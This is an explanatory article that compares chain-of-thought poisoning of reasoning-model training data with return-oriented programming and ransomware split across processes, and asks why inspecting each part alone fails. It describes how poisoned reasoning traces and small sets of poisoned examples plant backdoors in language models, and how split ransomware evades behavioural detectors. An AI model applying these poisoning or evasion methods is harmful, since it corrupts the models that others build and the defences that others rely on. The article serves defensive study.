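# Return-oriented programming, split malware and decomposed chain-of-thought poisoning: does inspecting each part fail?

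## What are chain-of-thought poisoning and part-by-part inspection?

Chain-of-thought poisoning is an attack on the training of language models that write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. These models learn to reason this way partly from worked examples, and an attacker who tampers with the reasoning in those examples may change how the trained model behaves. A defender can respond to this and many other attacks with part-by-part inspection, which means judging each component alone, without considering what the components form together.

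Some attacks seem well suited to defeating that kind of defence. Return-oriented programming makes a hijacked program compute what an attacker wants by chaining fragments of the program's own code. Split malware divides its work among processes or files that each look ordinary. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest case, "decomposed reasoning poison", which is placed only in the reasoning and spread over several training examples. In all three cases, someone who checks the pieces one at a time may find little to object to. It is much less clear whether the checks fail for the same reason each time.

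### Training on reasoning traces

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it for a task on a far smaller set of examples. To teach reasoning, they use examples that each contain a question, a reasoning trace (one complete chain of thought) and a final answer. Foerster and colleagues use the example of finding the average total of two fair dice. The trace might go from one die's average of 3.5 to an average of 7 for two dice, which is the answer. An equally acceptable trace might start listing all 36 outcomes, stop halfway and return to the short method. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the trace, and then of the answer, more probable given the question. The trace is worth attacking because the model learns a way of reasoning as well as an answer.

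This training takes surprisingly little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 such examples in 26 minutes, using 16 graphics processors. The original model had solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the fine-tuned one solved 15. Assembling the examples took more work. The team gathered 59,029 questions, had a Google model write a trace and a solution for each, and then filtered the results for quality, difficulty and variety. They published the finished set, which Foerster and colleagues later used as the basis for their poisoning experiments.

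Anyone who wants the same gain can download reasoning traces instead of collecting them. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) counted 76,000 downloads a month for one collection, OpenThoughts-114k, and 2,000 for another, s1. Both are on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, which listed 1,130,423 public datasets in the autumn of 2026. One dataset trending at the time had 15,000 rows and came from an account called MoreThought, which used the dataset's name to advertise reasoning from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model.

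Foerster and colleagues assume an attacker who uploads a dataset, or a model already fine-tuned on it, and advertises good performance on reasoning tasks. The advertisement can be true. Chaudhari and colleagues found that models trained on their poisoned traces scored 10–15% better on standard reasoning tests, which gives people a reason to adopt the data.

Reading the file before use is hard because traces are long, and even unpoisoned ones are messy. Foerster and colleagues report that a trace often runs to between 4,096 and 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the s1 set, an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than the right results. A mistake or a strange detour is therefore weak evidence of poison.

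### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates it from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the attackers had chosen. It worked normally on images without the patch, which is why ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor. In text, the trigger can be a rare string or a person's name. Foerster and colleagues used the mathematical problem itself as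 the trigger, however the user worded it, so they didn't need to add anything to the user's question.

The crudest kind of poisoned example carries a wrong label, so a defender can catch it by checking labels. That check fails against clean-label poisoning, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines as poisoning in which a human judge would find every altered example correctly labelled. For reasoning data, the equivalent is to change only the trace and leave the question and final answer as they were. Chaudhari and colleagues, for instance, altered traces in organic chemistry examples, and the trained model gave biased recommendations when asked about online privacy. Because "clean-label" describes only the question and answer, such an example may still have a false statement in the middle of its trace.

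Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker intended. They usually report a second figure for inputs without the trigger, since a backdoor that fires on every input is easy to notice. An attack on a reasoning model can succeed in the reasoning trace but leave the answer unchanged, so its success rate can be very different for the trace and the answer.

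Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When the team fine-tuned already trained models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

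The figure of 250 is for a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the further training that a commercial model goes through. Later results suggest that the number needed varies considerably with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor for agents, which are models that operate software tools. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried very low poisoning rates in single training runs, and the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later training stages. These results still seem to support the narrower claim that adding clean data does not by itself protect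 a model.

Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, then had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that all mentioned one particular name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, the resulting model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others. They suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast, without which nothing in the data separates the effect of the name from the effect of the task.

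The amount of poison in a dataset is separate from how easy the poison is to recognize, although Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthiness" for both. Each of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained a stretch of random tokens that anyone who opened the document would notice immediately, but the documents are hard to find among billions of words. A reader who opened one of the number lists would not spot the poison, since the lists contain no German.

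### Part-by-part inspection and its two error rates

In part-by-part inspection, a defender decides separately whether each item looks acceptable. Virus scanners that examine one file at a time work this way, as do filters that read training examples individually. In whole-level inspection, the defender judges the combination, which may be the order in which a program's instructions run, a group of processes, a dataset, or the trained model.

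Two numbers describe how well any such check performs. The true positive rate is the share of bad items that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned. A filter flags 80 of the poisoned examples and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. Only about one in seven of the 575 flagged examples is poisoned. Deleting all 575 would remove 495 clean examples and leave 20 poisoned ones, which may or may not be enough for a backdoor.

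Judging a filter requires both rates, because its usefulness depends on the gap between them. A filter that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%, and one that flags half of all examples at random catches about half the poison, but both flag clean examples just as often. With a false positive rate of 40%, the filter in the example would throw out 3,960 clean examples to catch the same 80 poisoned ones.

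Split attacks complicate both rates, which assume that each item is either good or bad. A researcher who planted the pieces can score the filter on whether it flags them. But the filter checks each piece alone, and if the pieces are harmful only in combination, a single piece may contain nothing to detect. A low true positive rate could then mean either that the filter is poor or that no filter could detect the attack from a single piece.

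### What counts as a part

"Part" can refer to pieces of different sizes, and a check that works at one size may be useless at another. The table lists the sizes from smallest to largest.

| Software | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| **Instruction**: one command to the processor, such as adding two numbers | **Reasoning step**: one sentence or calculation in a trace |
| **Gadget**: a small operation built from short instruction sequences already in a program | **Training example**: a question with its trace and answer |
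| **Process**: one running program, with its own memory and permissions | **Dataset**: all the examples that go into a training run |
| **Whole system**: every process, file and connection on the machine | **Trained model**: the parameters that result from training |

Both columns are ordered by size, but they have little else in common, and a gadget does not strictly correspond to a training example. Most of the entries are both wholes and parts. For example, a training example is made up of reasoning steps and is itself part of a dataset. So a claim that inspecting the parts failed is hard to interpret without knowing which parts the defender inspected.

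The defences that NIST lists for machine learning fall at different levels of the right-hand column. One early method tests whether adding a single training example lowers the model's accuracy, and leaves the example out if it does. Another, activation clustering, groups the whole dataset by how a model represents each example internally, in the hope that the poisoned examples end up together. A third family examines the trained model instead of the data, before the model is deployed.

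The trained model differs from the other entries in the right-hand column. A running system still contains its processes, and a process still contains its instructions, so an investigator can work back from the whole to the piece. A trained model does not contain its training examples in the same way. Training turns them into a large set of numbers, so someone who finds a backdoor in the model may have no easy way to tell which examples put it there.

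### Three questions about split attacks

The question of whether inspecting each part fails can be divided into three. One is whether the parts are really harmless. "Harmless" could mean that a part looks ordinary to a reader, or that it does nothing when used alone. A part can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, a trace may contain a plainly false sentence and still have no effect by itself. Clarke and colleagues' number lists were harmless in both senses until they were combined.

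Something has to join the scattered fragments into a working attack. This could be an attacker who controls the order of execution, messages that pass between processes, or the training procedure and the model's own habits of reasoning. If the joining is unreliable, the attack may fail even where inspection has missed every piece. Checking the whole might work better than checking each part, but the whole can be very large, and a defender still has to know how to recognize a bad one.

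Foerster and colleagues do not draw the analogy with return-oriented programming, and neither their main text nor their reference list mentions the technique. They relate their attack to clean-label poisoning and to research on whether models can combine facts from separate training examples. The analogy is also weak in one respect, because a processor carries out a chain of gadgets exactly as the attacker arranged it, while a training example only makes some continuations more probable.

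## How did return-oriented programming defeat checks on code?

Return-oriented programming exploits the way a running program keeps track of its place. A program consists largely of functions, pieces of code that other parts of the program can call. A payroll program might call a function that calculates someone's tax, and that function might call another to round a number. After the rounding, the processor has to resume in the middle of the tax calculation. Each call therefore saves a return address, the location of the instruction to run once the function has finished. The program keeps these addresses in a region of memory called the call stack, with the newest on top. The function's last instruction, a "return", takes the top address off the stack and sends the processor there.

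The stack also holds the functions' working data, such as text that a user has typed. In C and similar languages, a program can copy text into a space on the stack without checking that it fits. If the text is too long, the excess overwrites what lies beyond that space, which may include a return address. An attacker who chooses the text carefully can put a different address there, and the processor will go to it when the function returns. The attacker has then hijacked the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run.

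### The rule against injected code

Shacham explained in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007) that an attacker of this kind must divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something the attacker wants. In the classic attack, one overlong piece of text did both. It contained new machine instructions and a false return address pointing to them, so the processor ran the attacker's code with all the program's permissions.

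Operating system developers responded with a rule called W^X, short for "write or execute", under which a region of memory can be writable or executable but never both. Whatever a user types has to go into writable memory, so the processor won't run it. Intel and AMD changed their processors to make the rule easier to enforce, and Windows, Mac OS X, Linux and OpenBSD all came to support it. W^X doesn't prevent the overflow, so an attacker can still choose where the program goes next, but only among code that was already there. The rule is a very simple form of part-by-part inspection, because the processor checks whether each region of memory is marked as executable, regardless of how execution got there.

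In 1997 a programmer using the name Solar Designer, who also wrote one of the first defences against injected code, suggested attacking a program without injecting any code, by sending it to one of its own functions. The usual target was the standard C library, or libc, a collection of common functions that nearly every Unix program loads, so the technique became known as return-into-libc. Shacham gives two reasons why W^X still seemed worth deploying. Attackers could only call library functions one after another, without the branching that injected code allows. They also depended on particular library functions, which the library's maintainers could remove.

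### Computing with borrowed instructions

Return-oriented programming avoids both limits by using pieces of code much smaller than functions. Shacham's pieces were typically two or three instructions long, and each ended in a return. A return makes the processor fetch its next address from the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can fill it with a list of addresses. The processor runs the piece at one address, reaches the return, and moves on to the next address in the list.

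Suppose an attacker has hijacked a program and wants to change a number in its memory from 20 to 25. No function in the program does this, but one ends by loading a number from memory into the processor, another ends by adding 5 to the number the processor is holding, and a third ends by storing the processor's number in memory. The attacker lists the addresses of these three code fragments on the stack. The processor loads 20, returns into the addition, which makes 25, and returns into the store, which writes 25 back to memory. Each fragment does what it normally does, and the attacker changes only the order in which they run. Real fragments fit together less neatly, so a single gadget, such as one that adds two numbers, may need several of them.

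Shacham searched for fragments in the version of libc that came with a 2005 release of Linux for x86, the processor family that Intel introduced and most desktop computers used. His search tool found thousands, and many of them were instructions that nobody had written. Instructions on x86 vary in length and follow one another with no gaps, which Shacham compares to English without spaces or punctuation. A reader who starts at the wrong letter can find "dress" inside "address", or "head" running across "the address". A processor that starts at the wrong byte likewise finds different instructions, and on x86 these are very often valid. Shacham tried to avoid the fragments that the compiler (the software that translates source code into machine instructions) had put there on purpose, but an attacker would have no reason to avoid them.

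Return-oriented programming also works on processors where there are no hidden words to find, because all instructions have the same length and start at fixed positions. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, a 2012 paper that combines and extends the early work, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues built an equally powerful set of gadgets from the standard C library on SPARC, a Sun Microsystems design of this kind. Other researchers extended the technique to at least four more processor families, including the ARM chips in most phones. Shacham had conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough fragments. Roemer and colleagues widened the conjecture to any sufficiently large body of code on any processor and operating system.

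"Enough" here means Turing-complete. A set of operations is Turing-complete if it can be combined to perform any computation that a computer can perform, given sufficient time and memory. Loading, adding and storing aren't sufficient, because a program made only of those steps runs once from top to bottom. It also needs conditional branches, which let it choose its next step based on a result and repeat steps in loops. Both the x86 and SPARC gadget sets included conditional branches, so attackers were no longer limited to straight-line code, as they had been with return-into-libc. Removing functions from the library didn't stop the attack either, since it called none. However, Turing-completeness doesn't give a hijacked program any permissions beyond those it started with.

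W^X and many other security systems rely on the assumption that keeping out malicious code is enough to prevent malicious computation. Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues (2008), in a talk called *Return-Oriented Programming*, say this assumption is false, because an attacker who controls the stack can build any computation from "known-good" code.

Roemer and colleagues limit their claims about what this means in practice. On most systems, a program can ask the operating system to change the permissions on a region of memory. As early as 1999, attackers knew how to make that request with a little borrowed code and then run injected code as before. Where this is possible, nobody needs to compute with gadgets, and Roemer and colleagues call Turing-completeness "irrelevant as a practical matter". It matters in practice only where memory protections cannot change, and their examples are the iPhone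 and a voting machine, the Sequoia AVC Advantage. They also don't claim credit for code reuse in general, which many people were by then calling return-oriented programming. Their contribution was to show that code reuse alone can do everything injected code can, so W^X fails in principle even if it is never switched off.

### Why inspecting the code finds nothing

The attack works only if the attacker has already hijacked the program's control flow and knows where the fragments are. Without the hijack, the three function endings in the example would never run in that order. Opportunities to hijack a program are common. Errors in handling memory, which include overflows, account for two thirds of the security problems in large bodies of code, according to *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024), a review of the defences now in use. To hide the fragments' locations, most operating systems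 load libraries at random addresses. Roemer and colleagues accept that this works unless the attacker can guess or learn the addresses. But it hinders injected and borrowed code equally, so its success doesn't support the idea of telling good code from bad.

The other condition is that the fragments belong to code the defender has already approved. Code signing confirms that nobody has changed a program since its publisher signed it, and this attack doesn't change the program. A virus scanner compares files with known malware, but here the file is the standard C library. Roemer and colleagues put both defenses in the same class as W^X because they all try to separate good code from bad, and all the code in this attack is good.

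A better scanner would not help. Shacham wrote a program that finds usable gadgets, but if the conjecture is right, a scanner that treated their presence as a warning sign would flag nearly every large program. Its true positive and false positive rates would both be close to 100%, making it useless as a filter. A low detection rate can mean either that the detector is weak or that there is nothing to detect, and return-oriented programming is a very clear case of the second.

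The attacker adds a list of addresses to the stack. The list is data that the processor never runs as instructions, so a rule about which code may run does not apply to it. The malicious program exists only as an ordering of approved pieces of code, and that ordering is stored on the stack, which none of these checks examine.

### An app that passed review

In *Jekyll on iOS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2013) tested the same idea directly on Apple's App Store. Apple reviews every app before release. iPhones also run only signed code, so they were among the few devices where computing entirely with existing code was practically useful. The researchers submitted an app that behaved acceptably during review, and Apple approved it after seven days, as Computerworld reported. After installing it on their own devices, they could make it post tweets, take photos, send email and text messages, and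 attack other apps without the user's knowledge. The malicious control flow came from rearranging code that Apple had signed, and it did not exist when the reviewers examined the app.

The researchers withdrew the app after the test, and nobody else had downloaded it. Apple changed iOS in response but did not explain how, according to Consumerist's *Researchers Find Way To Sneak Malicious Apps Through iOS App Store* (2013).

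This was one app and one review, so it cannot show how often Apple's reviewers would have missed a similar app. Ordinary return-oriented programming reuses code, such as libc, that was written by people who did not know it would be misused. Wang and colleagues wrote their app for the attack and left vulnerabilities in it so that they could take control later, which makes it closer to split malware, where the attacker also designs the pieces. A reviewer who looked for vulnerabilities might have rejected the app, but vulnerabilities are hard to find and look the same whether they are deliberate or accidental. The review failed partly because the harmful combination did not yet exist and partly because the reviewers missed the vulnerabilities already in the app.

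### Detectors that looked for returns

Inspecting the code does not reveal the attack, so researchers looked at how the code runs. A processor running a chain of gadgets departs from normal execution in at least two ways. It reaches a return every few instructions, while ordinary functions are usually much longer. It also returns from functions that nobody called, because the attacker wrote the addresses directly onto the stack. By 2010 several groups had built defences based on these differences. Checkoway, Davi and colleagues sort these defences into three families in *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*.

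Two research systems monitored a running program and raised an alarm after three consecutive fragments that each had five or fewer instructions and ended in a return. Others checked that each return went back to the most recent unfinished call. A third group changed the compiler to produce programs without return instructions, on the theory that return-oriented programming could not work without them.

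Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2010 that the attack does not need returns. A return is useful to an attacker because it jumps to an address held in memory and moves on to the next address in the list. Other short combinations of instructions have the same two effects. They are much rarer, but the researchers found that an attack could reuse a single one. They again obtained Turing-complete sets of gadgets, using large libraries from Linux on x86 and from Android on ARM.

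All three families of defence fail against this variant. Defences that count returns have at most one to count. Defences that check whether each return matches its call find no mismatch if the attacker can also take control without using a return. Removing return instructions from a program does not help, because the attack does not need them.

These detectors monitored the sequence of execution, where the evidence of the attack is, rather than inspecting each part in isolation. They still failed because they checked for a side effect of the first published version of the attack. Checkoway and colleagues acknowledged that the counters could also count jumps, but they expected attackers to find another substitute in response. They recommended a defence that does not depend on knowing what the attack looks like.

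### Checking the order of execution

The defence they had in mind was control-flow integrity, which starts from a description of the program rather than of the attack. Before the program runs, the compiler works out which moves between pieces of code the programmer could have intended. If piece A may call B or C but never D, any move from A to D is a violation, whatever the attacker's method and whether D is good or bad code. While the program runs, added checks compare each move with the permitted ones and stop the program if they find a violation.

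The checks are needed only for indirect moves, where the program reads its destination from memory that an attacker may have altered. Returns are indirect, as are many calls and jumps, such as the call a program makes after looking up which function should handle a mouse click.

Returns are the easier case because each one has exactly one correct target, the instruction after the call. A shadow stack enforces this by keeping a second copy of every return address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change. In an example from Roberts's (2026) talk on Arm's version, a function should return to instruction 7, but an attacker has changed the address on the normal stack to 42. When the function returns, the processor compares 42 with the 7 on the shadow stack and raises an error. The same check would stop a chain of gadgets linked by returns at the first link.

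The permitted destinations of indirect calls and jumps are much harder to determine. Becker and colleagues note that finding them exactly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every program, so practical systems approximate. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions that indirect calls can reach, and one particular call should only ever go to three of them. A coarse-grained system such as Microsoft's Control Flow Guard lets that call go to any of the 1,000. A fine-grained system such as the one in the Clang compiler accepts only functions that take and return the right types of data, which might leave 20, including 17 unintended ones that an attacker could still use.

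Processor makers have since built several of these checks into hardware. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) combines a shadow stack with indirect branch tracking, which requires every indirect call or jump to land on an instruction that marks a valid destination. This rules out most gadgets, which start in the middle of a function, but the check is coarse-grained because it accepts any marked destination. Arm's equivalent of indirect branch tracking is called branch target identification.

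Arm also protects return addresses in a different way, called pointer authentication. When a function starts, the processor computes a signature from the return address and stores it in the spare top bits of the 64-bit address, as *CVA6-CFI* (2026) describes. The processor checks the signature before the function returns, and the check fails if someone has altered the address. The signature replaces the second copy of the address that a shadow stack keeps. *CVA6-CFI* itself adds shadow stacks and marked destinations to RISC-V, an open processor design, so these defenses have spread beyond the two largest vendors.

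The table shows when each feature became available. The dates for Intel's features come from Tharwani (2026), *A technical deep dive into Intel CET Implementation in Linux*, and the dates for Arm's come from Roberts.

| Feature | What the processor checks | Earliest hardware | Linux support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow stack (x86) | Returns | Intel 11th generation, AMD Zen 3 | 6.6 (2023), for user programs |
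| Indirect branch tracking (Intel) | Indirect calls and jumps | Intel 11th generation | 5.18 (2022), for the kernel |
| Pointer authentication (Arm) | Returns, and other addresses if the compiler signs them | Armv8.3-A | 5.0 |
| Branch target identification (Arm) | Indirect calls and jumps | Armv8.5-A | 5.8 |
| Guarded Control Stack (Arm's shadow stack) | Returns | Armv9.4-A | 6.13 |

### Protection that exists but is switched off

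In *How to enable Intel CET*, h3xduck (2025) found that even on hardware that supports both halves of Intel's design, Linux enforces shadow stacks only for user programs and branch tracking only in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The processor therefore checks the returns of a user program with a shadow stack, but does not protect that program against the variant that Checkoway and colleagues built without returns.

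Even the shadow stacks are often off. Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, has compiled most of its software with the necessary markings since 2018 but had not switched the feature on by default as of the summer of 2026. According to Fedora's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026), the system would check each program and the libraries it loads at startup, and turn the shadow stack on only if all of them have the marking. One unmarked library would leave the entire process unprotected, without any warning. If a protected program later tried to load an unmarked library, the load would fail. Firefox and Chrome, which handle a great deal of untrusted data, were not yet compatible.

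Members of Fedora's engineering committee worried that the change would break Nvidia's graphics drivers and many Python packages. In July 2026 they approved it by eight votes to none, but moved it from release 45 to release 46 on condition that both problems were fixed first (*Change*, amoloney, 2026). A post on Python's discussion forum, *Building extensions with hardening flags (via manylinux)*, gives spring 2027 as the date for that release. The difficulty is that a check on the whole program requires every part of the program to support it. Speed does not seem to be the obstacle, since Fedora's proposal reports that a shadow stack causes no measurable slowdown on typical workloads.

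Windows is further along. It offers shadow stacks for user programs, and Microsoft's *Kernel Mode Hardware-enforced Stack Protection* describes extending them to the kernel. The kernel protection is off by default, and a computer cannot enable it while certain incompatible drivers are installed. Some of those drivers deliberately alter return addresses to hide how they work from competitors. A shadow stack cannot distinguish this from an attack, so checks on the whole can produce false positives too.

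Becker and colleagues measured how widely control-flow integrity was used by examining more than 77,000 files from two versions of Windows and 33 Android system images from seven manufacturers. On Windows, only 2.63% of files lacked it, but the protection was coarse-grained except in preview versions. On recent Android images, less than 17% of programs and libraries had it, and every Android program they examined relied on at least one unprotected library. Because Clang's implementation doesn't check indirect calls into unprotected libraries, they conclude that the protection Android files did have was ineffective. The figures are from 2024 and cover only software checks, so they may understate the hardware protection in newer phones.

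Apple has probably gone furthest in using pointer authentication, helped by designing both its processors and its compilers. Hunt (2026) reports in *Pointer Authentication* that Apple has supported it since the iPhone XS and on every Mac with an Apple processor, and uses it in both the kernel and ordinary programs. Linux and Windows on Arm also use it, mainly to protect return addresses.

### What the order of execution does not reveal

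Some weaknesses would remain even if every program used these defences. Pointer authentication prevents an attacker from forging a signed address, but Hunt points out that the attacker may still copy a genuine one and use it in the wrong place. Compilers can prevent this by tying each signature to the location where the program stores the address. However, this also breaks legitimate programs that move blocks of data around in memory, so compilers cannot do it everywhere.

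The approximations in control-flow integrity also leave room for attacks. Researchers have repeatedly built attacks that use only permitted control transfers, by chaining whole functions or longer stretches of code that the checks accept. Fine-grained systems make this harder because they permit fewer destinations for each call, but Becker and colleagues judge that the schemes can only limit the number of available gadgets, not guarantee their absence. They also report that there is no agreed way to measure how much security a scheme provides. The usual method is to count the destinations it rules out, but a scheme could rule out 99% of them and still leave the one that an attacker needs.

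Roemer and colleagues wrote that control-flow integrity provably prevents hijacking. That is true of the ideal version, which has an exact list of permitted control transfers, but the systems in use fall short of it. They also still depend on W^X, the rule that return-oriented programming defeated, because an attacker who could rewrite the program's code could delete the checks.

Data-only attacks change what a program does without making its code run in an order the programmer didn't intend. For example, a program might store a yes-or-no value for whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who can overwrite memory might change "no" to "yes" without altering any addresses. The program then follows a path its programmer intended only for administrators. Each return still matches its call and each jump lands where it should, so neither a shadow stack nor control-flow integrity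 detects a violation. Becker and colleagues say that control-flow integrity is not designed to stop such attacks.

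## How did malware split across processes, packets and files escape detection?

Each part of split malware exists only to contribute to the attack, unlike the borrowed code in return-oriented programming. A part may therefore carry traces of its purpose that a defender could find by inspecting it alone. The best evidence on whether defenders find these traces comes from ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key.

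### Scoring a process by what it does

Antivirus software traditionally searches files for signatures, which are byte patterns found in known malware. Attackers can avoid signatures with tools that produce thousands of differently written copies of the same program. Behavioural detectors instead monitor what a program does while it runs. Ransomware has to find the victim's files, read them and write encrypted versions, however its code is written.

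The detector turns this activity into a few numbers, called features. A classifier trained on recordings of ransomware and ordinary programs then predicts which of the two produced them. *The Naked Sun* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2019) describes ShieldFS, a research system that uses six features. ShieldFS counts how many folders a process lists and how many files it reads, writes and renames. It also measures the share of files of a given type that the process touches and the average entropy of the data the process writes. Entropy measures how unpredictable data is, and encrypted data has nearly the maximum. Each feature is weak evidence alone, since a photo organizer might rename hundreds of files, but few ordinary programs score highly on all six.

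ShieldFS totals each process's activity separately. It checks these totals repeatedly, starting when the process has accessed 0.1% of the files on the machine, and raises an alarm after three bad results in a row. It also has a classifier that totals activity across the whole machine, but uses it only when the result for a single process is unclear. RWGuard, another research system, counts each process's disk operations over three seconds and checks for suspicious file changes only if the counts are suspicious. Both systems examine wider evidence only after an individual process looks suspicious.

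### Three programs in place of one

A behavioural detector needs a rule for which events to examine together. In 2011, most antivirus products grouped the events in one process, or in a process and those it had started. Ramilli, Bishop and Sun (2011), in *Multiprocess Malware*, argued that malware divided among unrelated processes would escape such a product even if the processes together did everything the original did. Unlike some older two-part viruses, in which one part still performed the malicious action, this malware would have no single process that performed it.

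The researchers' test case was BullMoose, a simple piece of malware that saves a malicious web page on the computer, changes a Windows setting, and opens the page in Internet Explorer. They made each action a separate program and added a way for the three to coordinate. Nearly all of the 43 antivirus tools that scanned the original flagged it, but none flagged any of the new programs. In a test of behavioural detection, ThreatFire blocked the original but let all three processes run.

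A stricter scanner would not have helped much. Many legitimate programs save web pages, change settings or open a browser, so a signature for any one of these actions would produce many false positives. A scanner looking for gadgets in the standard C library has a similar problem. However, one small piece of malware is weak evidence about malware in general.

Ramilli and colleagues proposed two countermeasures. A detector could look for connections among all the events on the system, including those in unrelated processes, but they expected the constant checking to slow down home computers. It could also look for the effects of an attack instead of the actions that lead to it. One antivirus system caught the divided BullMoose this way because it monitored changes to Internet Explorer's start-up page. Such a check works regardless of which process made the change or how many processes were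 involved.

### Ransomware that shares out its work

*The Naked Sun* is named after an Isaac Asimov novel in which robots that cannot knowingly harm people each perform an apparently innocent action, and the actions together kill someone. De Gaspari and colleagues chose ransomware because its behaviour is so distinctive that behavioural detectors should catch it easily. They tested ShieldFS, RWGuard and a beta version of Malwarebytes Anti-Ransomware, a commercial product whose inner workings they did not know.

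To test the two research systems, the team took recordings of the file operations of 42 ransomware samples, divided each as if several processes had shared the work, and had the detector classify every share. They also wrote a working prototype that encrypted the files on a virtual machine, and ran it against all three detectors.

The attacks divided the ransomware's work among processes in three ways. In process splitting, each process performs all of the ransomware's operations, but on fewer files, so the detector measures typical ransomware behaviour in smaller amounts. In functional splitting, each process performs only one kind of operation. It might write to many files without reading any, so some of the features the detector measures are high and others are zero. In mimicry, each process performs about as many operations of each kind as an ordinary program does, so its features look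 ordinary too.

| What each process does | ShieldFS detection rate | RWGuard detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the work | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| The same work on fewer files (process splitting) | 65.5% with 2 processes, 20.1% with 10, 16.7% with 100 | Falls sharply to about 10%, then slowly to 0% |
| One kind of operation (functional splitting) | About 2.5% with 4 processes, 0% with 20 | 0% |
| Activity at ordinary levels (mimicry) | 0% | 0% |

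Malwarebytes also missed the prototype, whether it used functional splitting or mimicry. The percentages in the table are true positive rates for individual processes. The detectors stayed the same throughout, so their false positive rates did not change.

Process splitting was the least effective of the three. ShieldFS continued to flag some processes until there were about 11,000 of them, and a sudden burst of thousands of similar processes would be conspicuous. Functional splitting worked so well because a process that did only one kind of file operation looked more like an ordinary program than like any ransomware in the classifier's training data. All 383 ransomware samples in the ShieldFS dataset listed, read, wrote and renamed files, while only about 19% of ordinary programs did all four. When each process did two kinds of operation, ShieldFS at first still flagged 70–80% of the processes.

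Some of these figures need qualifying. LaPointe (2021), in *Detecting Evasive Multiprocess Ransomware*, a master's thesis supervised by one of the *Naked Sun* team, repeated part of the work and explains how the team obtained its results. The team had to rebuild ShieldFS from its published description because its developers could not share the code for patent reasons. ShieldFS evaluates processes with 121 classifiers, and the 98.6% is their average individual accuracy, not the accuracy of their combined decision. The team also tested RWGuard without its decoy files, which no legitimate program has a reason to touch.

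LaPointe added the missing step that combines ShieldFS's results into one verdict. The rebuilt system caught all the undivided ransomware in his test, but only 43–47% when two processes each performed two kinds of operation, and none when 20 processes shared the work. The main finding therefore still holds, and the full system did worse against lightly divided ransomware than the averages had suggested.

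There is less evidence that criminals use the technique. The WannaCry and Petya ransomware each ran several processes but used only one for encryption. In 2021, LaPointe still called the fully divided kind "as-yet hypothetical".

### What the separate processes gave away

A process that writes to thousands of files and never reads any is unusual, even if it doesn't resemble ordinary ransomware. The *Naked Sun* team later trained a new classifier, built like ShieldFS, on both functionally split and undivided ransomware. It detected about 97% or more, even when as many as 200 processes shared the work. Another version, trained only on examples with up to 10 processes for each kind of operation, still detected 92% when there were 25 for each kind and about 86% when there were 50.

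The new classifier still judged one process at a time. ShieldFS had failed because its training data contained no examples of this behaviour, and the team concluded that the failure was not an intrinsic limit of behavioural detection. No amount of training would fix a scanner that looks for gadgets.

The traces become fainter as each process does less. LaPointe trained the rebuilt ShieldFS on ransomware divided to the same degree as the ransomware used to test it. It caught about 95% with 10 processes in each group, 72–75% with 80, and 35–38% with 320, all without a false alarm. Part of the decline may come from the rule that requires three bad results in a row. The checks depend on how many files a process has accessed, so a process that accesses few files gets few checks.

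Retraining is less promising against mimicry, because a mimicry process is designed to have the same features as an ordinary program. De Gaspari's team concluded that a more sophisticated classifier may not be enough unless designers also rethink the features. In process splitting and some forms of mimicry, a single process still encrypts files and would do damage even if all the others stopped. The detector misses this process because it measures overall file activity, and a small amount of encryption can produce the same totals as a small amount of ordinary work.

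### Watching the machine and its files

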